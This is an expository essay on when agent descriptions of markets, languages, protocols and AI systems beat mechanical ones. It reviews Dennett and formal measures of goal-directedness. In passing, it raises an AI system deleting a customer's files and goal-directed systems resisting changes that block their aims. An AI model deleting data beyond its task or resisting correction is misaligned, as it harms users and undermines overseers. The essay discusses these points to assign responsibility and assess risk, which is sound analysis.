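# When a market, a language, a protocol or an AI system is usefully described as an agent

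## What it means to describe something as an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry broadly defines an agent as anything that can act, and agency as the use of that ability. People are the clearest examples, but everyday speech also describes many other things as acting. Financial journalists write that the market reacted to the news. Linguists write that English borrowed the word "tycoon" from Japanese. Programmers say that Bitcoin wants miners. Bitcoin is a protocol, a set of rules by which many computers keep a shared record of payments, and miners are the operators whose machines add entries to that record. Users say that an AI system working through a task with search and coding tools is trying to finish it.

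Each sentence has a mechanical counterpart. Thousands of people and trading programs changed their orders, and the price fell. Some English speakers used a Japanese word, and others copied them. The Bitcoin software credits new coins to whoever adds a valid batch of entries, and people run the machines to earn money. A language model produced a command, a surrounding program ran it and fed back the result, and the cycle repeated. A mechanical description predicts a system from its parts, or from a rule linking inputs to outputs. It ascribes no goal to the system as a whole, though the people inside it may have goals. An agent description predicts the system from what it is trying to bring about and what it takes to be true. The market, the language, the protocol and the AI system are candidate systems, meaning that it is still open whether they are agents.

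### Three ways of predicting

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to predict from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance is to assume that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

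To describe something as an agent is to predict its behavior from the intentional stance, treating it as having aims. Predictions based on a thing's physical makeup are mechanical. So are predictions based on its design, such as that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for, as long as they rely only on the link between the setting and the ringing and don't attribute an aim to the clock.

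The most useful stance toward a system depends on a person's purpose, and different stances can be right about the same system at the same time. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described a chess-playing computer that had become too complex for even its designers to predict from its program. Its opponent does best to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be most rational. Someone redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance.

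The obvious worry is that anything would count as an agent. We could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett answers that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Lightning is harder to dismiss. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious. This description works as a guide to protecting pumps, even though nobody supposes that lightning wants anything.

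In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) addresses whether a successful agent description picks out something in the world or only a habit of the observer. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, printed in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, with random noise added. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule plus a list of exceptions takes fewer bits if the exceptions are few. By standard information theory, an efficient list of exceptions needs about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are flipped at random, and about 730 if 25 per cent are flipped. If half are flipped, the list needs the full 900 bits and the rule saves nothing.

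He then discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two "on" neighbours keeps its state, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. This rule fully determines every future state of the grid. Some very large configurations can carry out any computation, including playing chess. An observer who recognises that a configuration is playing chess can predict what it will do by working out White's best move, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The prediction may fail because the program plays badly or stray debris breaks it. But the agent description is still useful when the mechanism is completely known, which counts against the idea that we describe things as agents only because we don't know how they work.

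A description in terms of goals counts in favour of agency only if it does better than the best mechanical description that people can actually use. Compression alone is not enough, because a tide table compresses a great deal of data about the sea and nobody infers that the sea has goals. Researchers have since built formal measures for comparing the two kinds of description.

Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may each predict well over the long run and still disagree on crucial occasions, and that there need be no deeper fact to decide between them. In his example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown bets on a complicated pattern and expects few, and both may get rich. Two analysts with different accounts of what a market "wants" could be in the same position. Some interpretations are still worse than others, and Dennett notes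 that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

### Agency as a matter of mental states

Most philosophy of action starts by asking what distinguishes an action from a mere bodily movement. If somebody tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's body moves, the sleeper has not performed an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action, the usual answer is that desires, acts of will or, in modern versions, intentions bring an action about. On the standard conception, to act is primarily to act intentionally. The standard theory adds that an action is intentional because the agent's mental states and events cause it.

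Dennett holds that to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs to it. On the standard theory, the mental states must exist and cause the behaviour, and good prediction is at most evidence of them. A market therefore does not act, though its traders do, unless it has intentions over and above theirs. English and Bitcoin fail to qualify as agents for the same reason. Whether an AI system qualifies depends on whether any of its internal states count as intentions, which its behaviour alone cannot settle.

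Defenders of the standard theory need not claim that it covers every kind of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* treat it as an account of one central kind, intentional agency, and the main entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still be genuine agents. On this reading, one cannot infer from "the market reacted" that the market has a mind. The theory leaves open whether describing the market this way helps anyone predict prices.

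### Definitions that list conditions

Other researchers have tried to define agency without starting from minds. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions that they regard as jointly sufficient for agency.

The first is individuality: the system must itself mark the difference between what belongs to it and what does not. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because an observer finds it convenient to group them. A living cell produces and repairs its own membrane. Next comes what they call interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. They decline to define this by energy spent, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work, or by statistical influence, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look almost the same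 on the way down. They write *S* for the state of the system, *E* for the state of the environment and *Q* for the conditions that constrain their interaction:

*dS/dt = F(S, E)* and *dE/dt = G(S, E)*, both under conditions *Q*

*Δp = H(S)*, for some *p* in *Q*, during a limited interval

The first line is symmetrical because each side affects the other. The asymmetry comes from the second line, where the system changes one of the conditions of the interaction. For example, the diver uses muscles to jump off solid ground, and gravity then causes the fall. The paper acknowledges that this account of modulation is incomplete.

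Their remaining condition is normativity. The system must regulate its interaction by norms that it can meet or fail to meet and that come from its own organisation. Tremors in Parkinson's disease originate in the person but are not regulated by any norm, so they are not actions. A kitten warmed by its mother has its needs met, but the mother regulates the interaction. A bacterium that swims towards food satisfies all three conditions. The full definition describes a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help to keep some of these processes going.

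Most robots do not qualify as agents in this sense, because a designer supplies both their unity and their standard of success. But an agent need not be alive. Its component processes may be habits or social practices as well as chemical reactions, so this approach does not rule out a market or a language from the start. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show groups and human-machine systems to be autonomous agents.

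Computer scientists needed a more permissive definition, chiefly to tell software agents from ordinary programs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about ten definitions and proposed their own. On their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. A thermostat meets this definition, as Franklin and Graesser acknowledge, but a payroll program does not, because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change its next input. The agenda may come from a designer, which Barandiaran and his co-authors do not allow. For Franklin and Graesser, whether something is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light.

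One definition in their survey, by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995, became known as the weak notion of agency. It requires an agent to have autonomy (operating without direct intervention and with some control over its actions and internal state), social ability (communicating with other agents), reactivity (responding in good time to changes in the environment) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative towards goals).

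In *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, Huhns and Singh propose a test for agenthood rather than a definition. A program passes if, when a second copy runs beside it, each copy behaves differently because of the other, beyond merely slowing down. Spreadsheets and mail-handling programs fail, as do simple document-finding "agents", since two of them would just give the user every document twice. The test requires no access to a program's internals, but it measures sociability, so a solitary creature that ignored its own kind would fail even though it plainly acts.

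### Ten properties

Ten properties recur in these definitions or in the cases where they are hard to apply. The table gives each property a fixed meaning and compares the three definitions that list conditions.

| Property | Meaning | Barandiaran and colleagues | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The line between what belongs to the candidate system and what belongs to its surroundings | Required, and drawn by the system | Assumed | Assumed |
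| Persistence | Remaining identifiable as the same system over time | Required | Required | Not stated |
| Component replacement | Continuing while members or parts are exchanged | Not stated, though cells do it | No | No |
| Sensing | The system's state coming to depend on the state of its surroundings | Implied | Required | Required |
| Memory | A record of the past, inside or outside the boundary, that alters later behaviour | Not stated | Optional | Not stated |
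| Actuator | Any means of changing the surroundings, including people who act on the system's behalf | Required | Required | Required |
| Resource acquisition | Obtaining what the system needs to continue or to act more | Implied by self-maintenance | No | No |
| Goal | An outcome the system tends to reach from many starting points and in spite of disturbances | Required, from within | Required, from any source | Required |
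| Adaptation | A change of behaviour, in response to changed conditions, that keeps up or improves progress towards a goal | Required | Learning optional | Timely response only |
| Reproduction | The making of new systems that resemble the old one because they derive from it | No | No | No |

Every column includes sensing, actuators and goals, at least by implication. No column includes reproduction, but it is on the list because people often describe languages as living and spreading. Component replacement is there because it matters for markets and protocols whose participants come and go. Autonomy has no separate row because the boundary and the source of the goals each cover part of it. Dennett's account would not add a column of requirements, since he thinks the properties matter only insofar as they make the intentional stance succeed. Franklin and Graesser quote Russell and Norvig's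 leading AI textbook, which describes the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". People still dispute whether there is nonetheless a cut-off between agents and other systems.

### What "usefully" covers

Whether it is useful to describe a system as an agent depends on the purpose, which may be to predict the system, choose how to intervene in it, or anticipate how it will resist.

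Describing something as an agent usually yields only coarse predictions. Dennett points out that we cannot use the intentional stance to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but we can use it to be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today. An analyst who says that the market expects a cut in interest rates can predict that prices will barely move if the cut comes and will move sharply if it does not. The phrase summarizes many separate positions well enough for that prediction.

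Describing something as an agent indicates which interventions will make a difference. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and Dennett observes that what passers-by understand by it predicts the crowd better than its colour or lettering. A restaurant owner in Tokyo should therefore try translating the sign before repainting it. With an AI system, the corresponding choice is between restating the task and changing the software.

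A system with a goal should resist changes that get in its way. If someone opens a window in a heated room, a thermostat will keep the boiler on for longer, but a heater on a timer will not. People who expect a system to try other routes to an outcome when the first is blocked will plan differently from people who expect it to stop. If the system never had the goal, that planning is wasted, and a description that worked in familiar conditions may fail in new ones. In the LessWrong discussion *grokking the intentional stance*, one contributor accepts the stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency but denies that it can support arguments about the risks of AI, which need further evidence, such as details of how a system works inside.

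Agent language also misleads, most often by making a system sound more unified than it is. On a day when "the market was nervous," someone bought every share that someone else sold. A market is a composite system, meaning that its parts are themselves agents, and ascribing a single mood to the whole hides the division among them. This matters little when predicting tomorrow's index, but it makes it much harder to predict who will object to a new trading rule.

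Describing something as an agent can imply plans that nobody made. Saying that English "borrowed" the word "tycoon" suggests that the language noticed a gap and filled it, when individual speakers had their own reasons for using the word and nobody chose it on behalf of the language. Similarly, "Bitcoin wants miners" presents a payment rule that programmers wrote as a desire. The phrase is harmless as shorthand for the rule, but it misleads when someone uses the desire to predict something the rule does not support, such as Bitcoin thinking of a new inducement if the miners leave.

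The most serious error in calling something an agent is to shift responsibility away from people. Franklin and Graesser distinguish two ordinary senses of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. When an AI system deletes a customer's files, it is easy to blame only the system if we think of it as an agent in the first sense. The second sense directs attention to whoever gave it access and set it the task. Dennett held from the start that we can treat a chess computer as having beliefs and desires whether or not it belongs to the community of moral agents. The fact that a description predicts what a system will do is no reason to excuse the people who built it, deployed it or profit from it.

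## When an agent description predicts better than a mechanical one

An observer can compare an agent description with a mechanical one only if both give probabilities for what a system will do. The better description gave a higher probability to what the system then did. Researchers have turned Dennett's idea into mathematics along these lines in two main ways. One compares agent descriptions directly with mechanical ones, and the other measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does.

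### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calls a system a device when an observer describes it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by what it optimises. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained. The agent description is more useful for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its neural networks can play at a high level just by reacting to the current board. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

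The observer starts with a record of the system's inputs and outputs. Since the observer doesn't know which device might have produced the record, they consider many possible devices, give each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and average the probabilities that the devices give to the recorded outputs. This average is called a mixture. The observer then builds a second mixture from possible agents, each with a different goal:

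*D* = sum over devices *d* of *weight(d)* × *P(outputs | inputs, d)*

*G* = sum over goals *u* of *weight(u)* × *P(outputs | inputs, u)*

If the observer thinks beforehand that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

*P(agent | inputs, outputs) = G / (D + G)*

A goal alone doesn't determine how probable each action is, because real agents make mistakes. "Agents and Devices" (Orseau et al., 2018) therefore assumes that an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose that a system has four possible moves, that exactly one is best at each step, and that it takes the best move ten times in a row. This run has a probability of 1 in 11 under that goal, compared with about 1 in a million under random guessing. If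 one of the ten moves is a mistake, the probability under the goal drops to 1 in 330, which is still far higher than under random guessing.

One test of this used a grid world, a simple simulated space of squares and walls. A triangle moves up, down, left or right among four coloured balloons. There are four possible agents, one for each balloon, and the calculation finds the best move towards each balloon from every square. A device uses much less information. It reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. The device mixture learns during the run. When the triangle first enters a situation, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has been in that situation six times and made the same move all six times, the mixture gives that move a probability of 7/10 the next time.

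The table shows each run's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the triangle's moves. Lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Heads straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
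| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

Circling is easy to describe as a set of reactions and serves none of the four goals. The inefficient route counts as agency even though it is nearly twice as long as necessary. The balloon is hard to reach, so a triangle that gets there probably didn't do so by reacting to one square at a time.

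When the moves are random, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But guessing each of the four moves with equal probability for 100 steps would score 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The formula compares only agents and devices, and their probabilities add up to 1, so one can be highly probable even when both predict worse than guessing. An observer should also check that the more probable description beats guessing.

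In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. An agent with a single fixed goal explains this badly. It scores 92.14, against 64.49 for the device mixture (lower is better), so the triangle looks like a device. Orseau and his co-authors then let the agent's goal change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, and the agent's score improves to 30.30. Goal changes can't explain every behaviour, because each one raises the score. A switch between four goals at step 20 adds about 4.4 points, so a system that seemed to change goals every few steps would soon look like a device again.

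These results come from runs that the experimenters chose, and the comparison was uneven. The agents had a map and a worked-out route to each balloon, while the devices could detect only one square and store only one move. A device that kept track of its position could have stored the whole route as a list of reactions. The grid world therefore shows that a goal plus a map can predict better than simple reflexes, but not that a goal predicts better than the best available mechanical description.

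### Scoring behaviour against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming it optimises a particular utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The proposed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

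We first need a model of how a mouse with this goal would behave. Requiring it to be perfect would exclude any mouse that makes mistakes. The model therefore includes a mouse for every level of success that is possible, and each of these mice behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving that level of success. This is the "maximum entropy" in the name, and its purpose is to avoid assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. In the example, the model mice all follow one formula:

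*P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)*

The number β stands for how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. The next step is to find the β that best predicts the real mouse. The formula gives 0.8 when β is ln 2. We then take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves:

*0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50*

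Guessing left or right at random gives an average of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the improvement over guessing, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from its goal, so its average is 0 and its score is 0.69.

The score adds up the improvement over all of a system's decisions. It ranges from zero to the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so ten choices between two options can give at most 6.9. MacDermott and his co-authors interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed and not random. A system that makes more decisions has more chances to provide such evidence, so a system scoring 6 is not necessarily more of an agent than one scoring 0.6.

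The score stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by any nonzero number or add a constant. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we fixed β at 1 instead of fitting it, the average for a perfect mouse would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed just because we had changed the units.

A system also scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. If none of its actions change its expected utility, the goal doesn't help predict which action it will take, so the model predicts no better than chance. A rooster therefore scores zero for trying to make the sun rise, even if it crows before every sunrise.

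A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and a very negative β predicts this mouse perfectly. Similarly, a relief agency that reliably made famines worse would score as highly for ending famine as one that reliably ended them. MacDermott and his co-authors point out that the score measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistent failure is no more accidental than consistent success. They suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. This corrected score is better for identifying what a system is trying to achieve.

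Often we don't know a system's goal. We can then choose some variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score over all utility functions that depend on them. MacDermott and his co-authors tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top, and wind that sometimes blows the system towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and, for each size, scored the best policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The score was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. The larger goals scored lower because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead of using the true one, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the system always went to the nearest goal squares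 and so appeared to be aiming for those specifically.

The other experiment added random mistakes to the system's behaviour. At a mistake rate of only 10 per cent, the score for the true goal was 2.4, far below the scores for perfect policies. This is probably because the model assigns a lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, and a system that makes random mistakes next to a cliff doesn't fit this pattern. The score therefore depends on what kind of mistakes we expect an agent to make, as well as on its goal.

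The score also can't always distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and his co-authors prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through some earlier one, it scores at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A system that aims at something next week will also appear to aim at whatever must happen tomorrow to bring it about. Someone looking for signs of goals therefore doesn't need to watch for long, but will find it harder to tell which goal the system has.

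For our purposes, the score's biggest limitation is that it compares a goal with guessing, not with a mechanical description. The rule "go towards the cheese four times out of five" predicts the mouse exactly as well as the goal does. A high score shows that a goal fits the behaviour, but we still need a comparison like the one Orseau and his co-authors made to show that the goal predicts better than a rule.

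### Why some goal always fits

Without restrictions, both methods would be useless, because we could find a goal to fit any behaviour, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*.

In one formal account, an observer can attribute a goal and beliefs to any system with a finite set of inputs and outputs, even one that behaves partly at random. The observer describes an imaginary environment, which the system supposedly believes it is in, and an event in that environment that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance that this event happens at least once. The imaginary environment doesn't need to resemble the real one, since agents can have false beliefs.

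Every system has at least one permissible attribution of a goal and beliefs, because in an environment where success never happens, all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal. This attribution doesn't help us predict what the system will do. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour must be the only optimal behaviour, so that someone who knew the goal and beliefs could work out exactly what the system would do.

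The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a system can meet this requirement exactly when its behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history. For any deterministic system, we can invent an environment that offers some chance of success as long as the system does what it actually does, but makes success permanently impossible if it ever does anything else. The system's actual behaviour is then the only optimal behaviour. (Success must never become certain along the way, because after that the system could do anything without reducing its chances.) Conversely, a system that behaves randomly is a mixture of other possible systems, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random system can't be the only optimal one.

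We can therefore describe the circling triangle as an agent that believes disaster will follow if it ever stops circling. This is a mathematical version of Dennett's example of the lectern, which can be described as staying put because it wants to. McGregor et al. call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and direct it at the approach of Orseau et al., because it shows that a system's behaviour needs no distinctive feature to be optimal for some goal.

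Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system receives new information also fails to exclude contrived goals. McGregor and colleagues show that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible at the next step, and that the update is a form of Bayesian reasoning. The fear of disaster attributed to the circling triangle therefore passes this test as well as any other belief.

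The theorem doesn't refute the particular calculations in the grid world or the mouse example, but it shows that they depend heavily on which goals the observer allows, so the observer has to justify that choice. Orseau and his co-authors allowed only four goals in a known environment, and "keep circling" wasn't one of them. MacDermott and colleagues score a system only on outcomes in its surroundings, not on its own actions. They acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can depend on the actions themselves, so we would learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

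### Ways of excluding contrived goals

#### Preferring simple goals

Preferring short descriptions penalises goals such as "do exactly this list of things", which are as long as the behaviour they explain. In the version that Orseau and his co-authors describe, each extra bit in a description halves its weight. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, count a goal as simple if it rewards only a few of the possible transitions between states. They compare a policy's chance of being optimal for a random simple goal with its chance of being optimal for a random goal of any kind.

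Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to infer what they want if they may act irrationally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. To infer what the person wants, the observer must split the behaviour into a reward function, which represents the person's desires, and a planner, which represents how the person turns desires into actions, including any biases. Many different splits produce the same behaviour. The person might want nothing and have a planner that produces these actions regardless. They might be rewarded for each action they take and have a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Or they might have the opposite reward function and a planner that always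 picks the action with the lowest.

These three splits are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic split will be longer, because it must contain enough information to produce the behaviour and also say which parts come from desires and which from biases. Reversing both the desires and the planner in a split barely changes its length. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether a chess player who keeps winning is trying to win and playing well, or trying to lose and playing badly.

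This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the chess player, but less so for someone who only wants to predict the next move, because both descriptions predict the same move. The contrived splits are also no simpler than a plain description of the behaviour, so they give us no reason to prefer an agent description to a mechanical one.

Comparing agents with devices becomes difficult if a device can be any computer program, because the program can then contain a goal and a method for planning how to reach it. Orseau et al. note that turning an agent description into a device description then adds only the fixed length of the planning method. The agent description's advantage can never exceed that length, however much behaviour we observe.

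#### Limiting the observer's computation

An agent description can save a great deal of calculation, as with the chess-playing pattern in the Game of Life. A fair comparison with a mechanical description should count that saving, though it would matter little to an observer with unlimited computing power.

Orseau and colleagues suggest accounting for computation time with a "speed prior", which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. A device that contains a slow planning method then gets less weight. But their agent mixture loses no weight for the time its own planning takes, so under this rule almost everything might start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but they offer this only as an example of a possible correction and don't derive it from anything.

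If computation counts, the better description can also differ between observers. A physicist with a supercomputer and a child could correctly reach different conclusions about which description of the same toy is better. Orseau and his co-authors accept this, and define agency relative to the observer's knowledge and limitations. Their definition fits the idea that agent descriptions are useful for a purpose, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks agency belongs to the system alone.

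McGregor and his co-authors suspect that the solution lies in limits on the system. A system with little memory may do the best it can without doing the best possible. Suppose a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the right one a quarter of the time. Random behaviour can therefore be the only optimal behaviour for a driver without memory, which is impossible when there are no limits. Realistic limits thus change which behaviour a goal can explain. The researchers say that they have only begun to explore this, and they have no way yet to rank attributions.

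#### Predicting new situations

The most practical remedy is to test a description on behaviour that the observer didn't use to choose it. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the system would do in every possible situation, which leaves nothing to predict. Real observers have seen only some of a system's behaviour, and "It believes it must do exactly what it does" doesn't help them predict the rest.

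Suppose a mouse has always found cheese by turning left, and we then move the cheese and open a new path to it. We should expect the mouse to take the new path if its goal is to get the cheese, but not if it has a habit of turning left. The scores in the grid world include a mild form of this test, since each mixture predicts the next move using only the earlier ones. However, every move in a run took place in the same grid, so a new arrangement of walls and balloons would have been a harder test.

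How much such tests can establish depends on what we assume. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out strong assumptions under which experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must be able to see everything relevant and design new environments, and the agent must pursue the same goal perfectly in every environment. No market or animal meets these conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if we don't know how rational an agent is, we may not be able to determine what it wants even by watching it in many environments.

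Testing in new situations can still settle the more modest question of whether a goal helps us predict the system. MacDermott and his co-authors warn that their score applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest observing how behaviour changes when we intervene in the environment, as an earlier causal test of agency does. If a goal still predicts behaviour well after such changes, we can be more confident in it than in one that only fits the behaviour so far.

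### Whether the scores measure anything in the system

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score measures how well a system fits the formal model somebody chose for it, not a property of the system.

Some of their objections concern unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one trying its best. They conclude that the definition counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. A similar problem arises if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

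The way the score is calculated resolves most of this. When all policies achieve the same utility, they all score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means that the goal does not improve our predictions, which is the right result when the goal makes no difference to what we should expect. The black hole also scores zero, provided that the utility function values being swallowed on the left and on the right equally.

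The missing cheese does reveal a weakness in the score, though. A mouse that searches the corner where it used to find cheese has a goal and a false belief, and the score misses both because it uses the environment as it really is. McGregor and his co-authors can describe this mouse easily because they let the attributed environment differ from the real one, but the same freedom lets them find a goal for everything. A method that recognises mistaken agents has to limit which false beliefs it allows.

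Another objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? We can answer some of these questions by experiment, for example by replacing the cheese with a yellow block. If two candidate goals predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, we can use either one. An observer who needs to know the mouse's one true goal has a harder problem, because there may be no fact that decides between the two, as Dennett had already accepted.

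Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that each base their decisions on what the other does. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, so the standard method for calculating probabilities no longer works. Game theory offers ways around this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We can often remove the loop by dividing time into steps, so that each mouse responds to what the other did a step earlier. We can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment. The resulting score then holds only while that mouse's policy stays the same, which is a serious limitation for any system whose parts constantly adjust to one another.

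One alternative is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that a network doesn't store its goal in a recognisable form, since many different sets of weights can perform the same task. They concede that the choice of classifier may explain the failure. The experiment also used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's method, which they criticise, uses activations, the values a network computes while running. The result is a reason not to expect goals to be easy to find, but it doesn't show that finding them is impossible.

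Rajcic and Søgaard's general conclusion is less damaging than it first appears. Orseau and his co-authors already call their probability subjective, and once an observer has fixed the possible goals, the possible devices and the record of behaviour, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say they are open to using the scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly and apply the scores in suitable settings, though they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents. There is still no agreed definition to settle the matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, treats defining "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in an AI system as work still to be done.

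### What the measures need before they can be applied

Orseau and his co-authors assume "a clearly identified system" that receives inputs and returns outputs at separate moments. A triangle in a grid can easily be set up this way. For a market, a language or a protocol, someone has to decide what the inputs and outputs are before calculating anything.

An observer could take a market's output to be its prices, the number of trades or who ends up owning what, and each choice gives a different record to explain. The observer must then list candidate goals, which should concern something the system can affect other than its own output. If we treat prices as the market's actions and then ask whether it is trying to produce those prices, the fit will be perfect but meaningless. The list must also include the best mechanical descriptions people can make, because an agent description would too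 easily predict better than weak ones.

To calculate MacDermott et al.'s score, we must also be able to try different policies in the system's environment and see what happens. A record of past behaviour is not enough. Nobody can rerun the history of English with different borrowings, so an observer would have to use a simulation, and the score would be only as accurate as the simulation.

What counts as an input or an output depends on where the system ends. The adoption of the word "tycoon" was an action by English, and so an output, if English includes its speakers, but it was an input if they are outside it.

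## Boundary, persistence and the replacement of parts

It can be hard to say where a system ends even when it is much simpler than a language, and the best place to draw the line depends on what we want to know.

### Boundaries that move with the question

The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person holding a stick. When they tap the ground with it to find their way in the dark, they feel the ground at the stick's far end, so it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person. When they run a thumb along it to check for cracks, the stick is part of what they are exploring. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that nobody can assess a system's agency without first making choices of this kind. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the division between a learner's actions and its observations can also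 shift as its control and understanding of its surroundings grow.

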